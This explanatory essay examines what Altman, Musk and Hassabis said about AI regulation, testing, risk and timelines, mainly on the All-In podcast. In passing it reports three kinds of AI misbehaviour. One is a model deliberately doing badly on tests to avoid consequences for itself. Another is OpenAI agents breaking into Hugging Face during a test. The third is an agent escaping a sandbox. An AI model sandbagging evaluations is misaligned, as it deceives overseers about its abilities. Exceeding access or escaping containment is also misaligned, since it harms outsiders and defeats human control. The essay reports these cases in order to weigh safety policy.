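Altman said that airplanes go through a set of safety tests before they are certified, which is different from reading all of the manufacturer's code. Friedberg described this as reviewing a model's output rather than its internals, and Altman said this was the kind of safety testing that made sense.

The distinction makes technical sense because a model's weights are billions of numbers, and an inspector who read them one by one would learn almost nothing about what the model can do. Testing the model on dangerous tasks is more informative and exposes fewer trade secrets.

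Aircraft certification is a poor example of relying on tests alone, though, because American regulators also examine an aircraft's design. The usual standard for flight software, DO-178C, requires developers to review the code and trace it back to written requirements. Regulators had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Aviation therefore supports safety testing, but it also supports independent inspection of a system's design and code.

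Output tests can also miss some of what a model can do, because users who have better tools or train the model further may get more out of it than the testers did. A model may also behave differently when it has a reason to. In December 2024 the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, sometimes did badly on arithmetic tests on purpose after reading that a high score would have adverse consequences for it. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence for an AI model than for an aircraft wing, because a wing can't detect a test and change how it performs.

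The airplane comparison also has a timing problem, because an AI model, unlike an airplane still in the factory, can endanger outsiders before its release. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). A check before release would have come too late. SB 1047's duties began before training, which now looks like the better choice.

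Altman wanted an agency because he thought detailed laws would be out of date within a year. He said even true world experts could not get the rules right 12 or 24 months ahead. The 10^26 figure supports his view, since it covered almost nobody in 2024 but covers many models now. But an agency needs a law to give it powers, and an international one needs a treaty, which usually takes years. A law can set the duties and let officials update the details. SB 1047 already did some of this by making developers follow the state office's guidance, and the Assembly committee proposed letting the office redefine the covered models from 2027.

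Nobody asked what the agency would do about a model that failed. Altman didn't say whether it could block a release, inspect a data centre or punish a company. The nuclear agency can report a country in breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, each have a veto.

No one asked about countries that refuse to join, either. Large data centres are hard to hide, and only a few companies make the best chips, so outsiders could probably tell who was training very large models. Stopping them is harder than detecting them. Keeping the trained models from spreading is also harder, because anyone who has the weights can copy them onto a drive.

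The hosts mostly criticized lawmakers rather than Altman. Friedberg asked Altman how the industry could change the public mood before regulation brought on something like a new dark age. Palihapitiya had wanted an FDA for AI a year earlier, but now he asked whether Meta had the right solution in leaving its Llama models fairly unrestricted and adding a separate safety filter, Llama Guard. Altman said there were many safe ways to release a model at GPT-4's level. The hosts did not return to regulation in their recap.

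### Universal basic compute

Calacanis moved on to jobs and to the study of universal basic income that Altman had started in 2016. Altman said he wasn't a fan of most government programmes for the poor and believed that people would make good decisions if you just gave them money. But he now wondered whether "universal basic compute" might be better. Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind a future model such as GPT-7, and could use it, sell it or donate it to cancer research.

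The study's first results came out in July 2024. OpenResearch, the nonprofit that ran it, gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The $1,000 group spent more on food, rent, transport and helping others. They also worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower. They had less stress and better mental health in the first year, but the improvement faded. These results fit Altman's claim that cash would solve some problems but not others.

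The results are weak evidence about giving people computing power. Most people would probably sell their share, which would turn it into a cash payment that rises and falls with the price of computing. They would also depend on whichever company ran the model.

### Making AGI the mission

After the questions about the firing, Sacks asked Altman about OpenAI's purpose. He said many people would see AGI as the unintended result of something going horribly wrong, yet OpenAI had made it its mission. He asked whether this made people more afraid and how Altman reconciled the two.

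Altman accepted that it created a lot of fear. He thought AGI was unavoidable and would be tremendously beneficial, but he also thought the world had to get there in a reasonable way. Palihapitiya then changed the subject to equity.

Sacks identified a real tension, and Altman's reply only partly addresses it. If AGI is coming whatever OpenAI does, there is a case for having careful people build it. But AGI looks unavoidable largely because companies are racing to build it, and each can claim that the others would build it anyway. An agency with the power to stop a dangerous model would also make AGI less inevitable, at least for a while.

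### Altman's position since 2024

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, in line with what Altman had told the hosts. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill. Musk supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September because of which models it covered, according to Foley (2024). Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection applies even more strongly to a $10 billion threshold. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

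In May 2025, Altman told the Senate commerce committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be disastrous. He asked for a light federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules. He had also opposed state laws when he spoke on All-In earlier, but at that time he wanted someone to make sure the most powerful models were tested.

By September 2026, Altman was again asking for international rules. He told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. This goes further than his All-In proposal and resembles SB 1047, which also put the burden on developers before training. He called for common testing standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and said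 they should not lock in established companies.

The day before, Donald Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The United States might well be the first country to stay out of the agency Altman proposed. ABC News also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace.

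On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that made humanity lose control of its future. Two and a half years earlier, Altman had told Sacks that AGI was unavoidable. The statements are compatible, since others could build what OpenAI refused to build, but their emphasis is very different.

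The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox. It also said shared rules were needed so that careful companies didn't fall behind.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word, or part of a word, are on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. This avoids one fault of the dollar threshold, because a cheap model would count the same as an expensive one that predicts text equally well. But a company can train a finished model further to write code or run experiments, which may make it much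 more dangerous without improving its perplexity. Every company's model would also have to be scored on the same text, kept secret so that companies couldn't train on it.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In 2024 Altman had at least proposed an agency to do the checking.

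## What did Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis say about AI's future and its risks?

Elon Musk talked about AI at three All-In Summits in a row, and in 2024 he put the chance that it would wipe out humanity at one in five. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, spoke at the summit in September 2025. Both expected AI to surpass humans, though Hassabis thought this would take longer and require new ideas.

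### A counterweight to Google

The hosts released Musk's 2023 summit interview on 12 September that year, according to Notescast's *All-In Summit* (2023). According to Summify's *Elon Musk*, a machine-generated summary, he described AI as potentially the most significant and most dangerous technology people will ever create.

Much of what Musk said about AI was history. He said he had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 because Google had most of the talent and computers, and because he thought its co-founder Larry Page didn't take safety seriously. Page had called him a "speciesist" for siding with humanity against machines. According to TubeGraph's summary, Musk also worried that Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with extra votes in Google's parent company. OpenAI was supposed to be the opposite of Google, an open-source nonprofit. Fortune (2023) reported that week that Musk had told CNBC the profit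 motive could be dangerous in AI.

Musk now thought OpenAI had become what he had founded it to oppose. Benzinga reported that he told the hosts Microsoft had all of OpenAI's source code and the weights of GPT-4, and could "cut off OpenAI" at any time. He had a point. When OpenAI's board fired Altman two months later, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any staff who followed, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it had the rights and the people to carry on without OpenAI. Microsoft's hold has loosened since OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

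Musk's remedy was a third contender, made up of his new company xAI and Tesla, which he considered an underrated AI company. But by his own account, the first counterweight had become closed and greedy within a few years, so he needed a reason to expect better from the next one. He pointed out that Tesla had no shares with extra votes, so its board could remove him if he went crazy. The same was not true of xAI, a separate private company. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and Musk has long held most of SpaceX's votes through the same kind of shares he objected to at Google.

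OpenAI disputes Musk's account of its early years. According to a timeline it published in response to his lawsuit, Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a planned for-profit company in 2017, later said OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla, and left in February 2018. OpenAI was defending itself in court, so it had a strong incentive to choose the episodes that made him look worst. Still, the timeline makes it hard to believe that Musk objected to a for-profit OpenAI on principle.

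The timing of xAI's launch was also awkward for Musk. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Fortune (2023) noted that he officially launched xAI less than six months later, and OpenAI's timeline dates xAI to the same month as the letter. Musk could reply that xAI had nothing near GPT-4 to pause, and that pausing when nobody else did would have left him further behind. OpenAI and Google could also argue that pausing alone would set them back.

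At that summit, Bill Gurley had the audience shouting against regulation. But the day after the hosts released Musk's interview, Musk left a private meeting of senators and technology executives in Washington and told reporters that AI needed a referee.

### September 2024: one chance in five

A year later Musk put the chance of a good outcome at 80% and of annihilation at 20%. Asked what the 20% looked like, he said he didn't know, and began talking about how people would find meaning once AI could do everything better than they could. That is a problem with the good outcome, since it assumes people survive. The conversation then moved to computing clusters and robots. The public transcript doesn't label its speakers, as MuskWiki warns, so it's hard to tell which host didn't press him further.

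The hosts could have asked Musk about his theory of AI safety. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be one that tried to understand the universe, because it would find a universe with humanity more interesting than one without. The weakness in this theory is that an AI could be interested in humanity without wishing it well, just as biologists are interested in the mice they experiment on.

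In the same interview, Musk complained about how slowly the government approves rockets. SpaceX had a Starship ready to fly and was waiting for a licence, which came that October. Yet two weeks before the interview, he had backed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, saying it was a tough call and that he had favoured AI regulation for more than 20 years.

The two positions are compatible, because a rocket that blows up over an empty sea destroys only itself, and its owner can try again. Musk's own numbers also strongly support accepting delay in AI. Suppose, very generously, that a good AI would end all human death on the day it arrived. About 62 million people die each year, so with an 80% chance of a good outcome, a year's delay would lose about 50 million lives on average. Counting only the roughly 8.2 billion people already alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced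 the risk of annihilation by 0.6 of a percentage point, say from 20% to 19.4%.

It is harder to say whether a regulator would reduce the risk at all. Gurley would say it would mostly protect the leading companies. Musk had spent years dealing with the agencies that license rockets and cars, so he was unusually well placed to explain how an AI regulator could avoid their faults.

### September 2025: robots, scaling and Mars

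By the next summit, Musk had spent some months in Washington cutting government spending for Trump. Speaking by video, he called the government "basically unfixable" and said that if AI and robots didn't solve the national debt, "we're toast". The transcript in The Singju Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk on All-In Podcast* (2025) has no question about the risks of AI.

Musk talked at length about Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. A host introduced it as probably the greatest product in human history, and Musk said it would be the biggest product ever "if successful". He said the hand and forearm accounted for most of the engineering difficulty. Each arm has 26 actuators, the motor units that move it, and Tesla had to design them all because nobody sold them. He estimated that a robot would cost about $20,000 to $25,000 to make once Tesla was building a million a year.

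A host asked how much better a model gets with twice the computing power. Musk guessed that ten times as much would double its intelligence. He called this relationship logarithmic, but a logarithm would add the same amount of intelligence with each tenfold increase instead of doubling it. Under Musk's rule, intelligence grows as computing power raised to the power of 0.3 (the base-10 logarithm of 2), so twice the computing power would make a model about 23% more intelligent. It is less clear what the 23% would measure. Musk's example was a rise in IQ from 100 to 200, but IQ scores only rank people against one another, so a person who scores 200 isn't twice as intelligent as one who scores 100.

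He also explained how xAI was preparing training data. Its model, Grok, would take a document such as a Wikipedia page, work out what was true, half true, false or missing, and rewrite it. The next Grok would learn from the rewritten version. Grok's mistakes and its owner's opinions could enter the rewritten pages and then the next model, which would be poor at detecting them. The hosts didn't raise this risk. They suggested publishing the result as "Grokipedia", and one of them especially wanted it for the hosts' own biographies, calling the Wikipedia versions a disaster. xAI launched Grokipedia the following month.

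In September, the hosts did not bring up more pressing news about Grok from that summer. In July, Grok had praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. The next day, Musk presented Grok 4 and called it smarter than almost all graduate students in every discipline at once. He expected AI to turn out well for humanity, and said that even if it didn't, he would like to be alive to see it, according to Fortune (2025). xAI released the model without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish, and added one in August.

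Towards the end, Musk argued for a self-sustaining city on Mars as insurance against annihilation on Earth, for example by a third world war, a super virus or a meteor. He did not include AI among his examples, though a year earlier he had given it a 20% chance of annihilating humanity.

### The robot army and the job question

Musk was still worried about AI when he returned to the show on 31 October 2025. Tesla's shareholders were about to vote on a pay deal that could give him about a quarter of the company. In Speak AI's rather garbled transcript, *Elon Musk*, he raised the danger himself, saying he needed roughly 25% of the votes to make sure Tesla's robots stayed safe and there was no "Terminator" scenario. He said this would give him strong influence, but shareholders could still fire him if he went insane. He also said he wouldn't build a robot army if activist investors could easily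 throw him out.

In 2023 Musk had treated Tesla's power to remove him as a safeguard, but now he was asking for protection against it. A 25% stake would not give him control, and he still accepted that he might need to be removed. But his argument depends on robots being safer under him than under anyone the shareholders might choose instead, and the hosts didn't question that. Calacanis said he didn't think there was another Elon who could take over. The shareholders approved the deal a week later with more than 75% of the vote.

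Calacanis then asked how fast AI would take people's jobs and what society should do if it went too fast. Musk called AI a "supersonic tsunami" that was coming whether he wanted it or not, said he had tried to slow it down, and returned to the story of Page and Google. Calacanis, a friend of Musk's, confirmed on air that he had been there when Page called Musk a speciesist. The two then moved on to Altman's spending plans without returning to the question about jobs.

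An email that OpenAI had already published casts doubt on what Musk said about open source. He said that "open" had always meant open source, which he knew because he had chosen the name, and that OpenAI changed the meaning to "open to everyone" when it saw how much money there was to make. In the email, sent in January 2016, less than two months after OpenAI was founded, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. Sutskever explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI and that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk replied "Yup."

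Musk also called OpenAI's new open models broken and asked whether the hosts knew anyone who used them. Calacanis answered "Nobody," though people had downloaded them millions of times by then. OpenAI's licence was also less restrictive than xAI's terms for Grok 2.5, which Musk recommended on the show. Those terms forbid using Grok 2.5 to train other companies' models.

### How Musk's forecasts have turned out

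At the 2025 summit Musk guessed that AI might be smarter than any single human at anything "as soon as next year", and probably smarter than all humans combined by about 2030. In March 2024 he had given 2025 and 2029 for these milestones. At Davos in January 2026 he gave the end of that year or 2027 for the first, and 2030 or 2031 for the second. His date for the first milestone had slipped by at least a year in under two years.

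Whether Musk was right, as of 2026, depends on what "anything" means. AI now does better than nearly all experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but not yet at everything. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Claude Fable 5.2 did so 41% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A year earlier, the best agent did so 2.5% of the time. Musk's prediction seems to have been too early, but probably not by much.

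Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars and robots have been less accurate. In September 2023 he told the summit that Tesla's self-driving software was very close to being safer than a human driver, even unsupervised. In October 2025 he expected Teslas to be driving in Austin without safety monitors by the end of the year. Tesla tested some empty cars that December, and first carried members of the public without a monitor in January 2026, in part of the city. He also expected 500 or more robotaxis around Austin by the end of 2025, but outside trackers found a few dozen. In January 2026 he told investors that the Optimus robot was still in research and development and wasn't yet doing significant work in Tesla's factories.

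### What Hassabis thought was missing

Musk and Hassabis have argued about AI for more than a decade. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, once told Hassabis that a colony on Mars would give people somewhere to go if AI turned against them. Hassabis answered that the AI would follow them there.

Friedberg interviewed Hassabis alone at the 2025 summit, and much of the conversation was about products and science (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025). Hassabis showed Genie 3, a model that generates a world the viewer can move around in. It had learned roughly how objects and light behave from millions of videos, and paint marks on a wall were still there when the viewer looked away and back. He thought both AGI and robots would need this kind of understanding of the physical world.

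Hassabis was more cautious than Musk about robots. He expected a "wow moment" within a couple of years and eventually millions of robots, but said the software still needed work. He also said a company might wait before building a factory because, once it is making tens of thousands of one robot, it can't easily change the design, and a better one may appear six months later. Tesla faced that risk because it was finalising its third version of Optimus for production in very high volumes.

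Friedberg asked what current systems lacked, given that Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AGI was only a few years away. Hassabis said they lacked consistency. He called it "nonsense" to describe them as PhD intelligences, because they had some abilities at that level but could still get school mathematics or simple counting wrong if a user phrased the question a certain way. In his view, AGI has to perform at PhD level in every area. Altman had compared GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert the month before, and Hassabis's criticism of the PhD label also applies to Musk's boast about Grok 4.

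The systems also lacked continual learning, the ability to learn new things after training. A finished model's weights normally stay fixed, so the model can use a document that someone gives it, as ChatGPT did with Altman's medical paper, but doesn't permanently learn from it. Chatbots that remember their users mostly do so by saving notes and rereading them later.

Hassabis thought creativity was the main thing AI lacked. It might prove a conjecture someone gave it, but it couldn't come up with a worthwhile one. DeepMind's AlphaGo had found new strategies when it beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, but no AI could invent a game as beautiful as Go. He proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1901 to test whether it would discover special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905.

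This is a good test of the right ability, but it would be hard to run. There is far less text from before 1901 than modern models train on, and including a single later physics book would spoil the result. Judging the answer would also be difficult, because physicists already had many of the ideas behind special relativity by 1901. Hendrik Lorentz and others had worked out that moving objects might shrink and had introduced a separate "local time" for them. Einstein's advance was to drop the ether, the substance thought to carry light, and treat the different times as equally real, so a model that only reproduced Lorentz's equations would be impressive but would not pass.

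Hassabis estimated that AGI was five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035, and bet that it would take one or two more breakthroughs as well as larger models. Under Musk's rule, by contrast, more computers would be enough.

### The record since then

Friedberg asked whether progress was flattening, and Hassabis said DeepMind saw no sign of it. He was right. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

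This is far beyond what most people expected in 2025, but it still fits what Hassabis said, since Bernhard Riemann supplied the conjecture and the AI helped prove it. Another result from that month is harder to reconcile with his view. Mathematicians had long wanted to know how quickly the work of multiplying two large matrices, or grids of numbers, grows with their width. Many expected it to grow with an exponent of 2, but an OpenAI model proved that the exponent is 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. People had posed the question, but the AI had to find an unexpected answer as well as prove it. That is at least part of the creativity Hassabis said was missing, though a new theory on the scale of relativity would take much more.

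Hassabis has been too optimistic about biology. In January 2025 he expected Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, to have a drug in clinical trials by the end of that year. In September, Friedberg asked whether its drugs would be "in clinic soon" but didn't mention the earlier date. Hassabis said they would enter the preclinical phase, the laboratory and animal testing that comes before human trials, sometime in 2026. Drugs still have to be tested even if AI designs the molecules faster, which probably explains much of the gap between AI's records in mathematics and medicine.

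Regulation and catastrophic risk never came up in the interview. Hassabis said AGI would be the ultimate tool for science "if we build AGI in the right way", but Friedberg didn't ask what the wrong way would be. He also didn't mention that Hassabis had signed a public statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He asked where the electricity for AI would come from, which he said had been a big part of the hosts' Washington event in July. Hassabis replied that AI would save far more energy over ten years than it used.

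Hassabis did answer these questions in other interviews. At Davos in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, the early end of the range he had given Friedberg. The next month, at an AI summit in Delhi, he told the BBC that research into AI's threats was urgent and that the industry needed "smart regulation" of the real risks.
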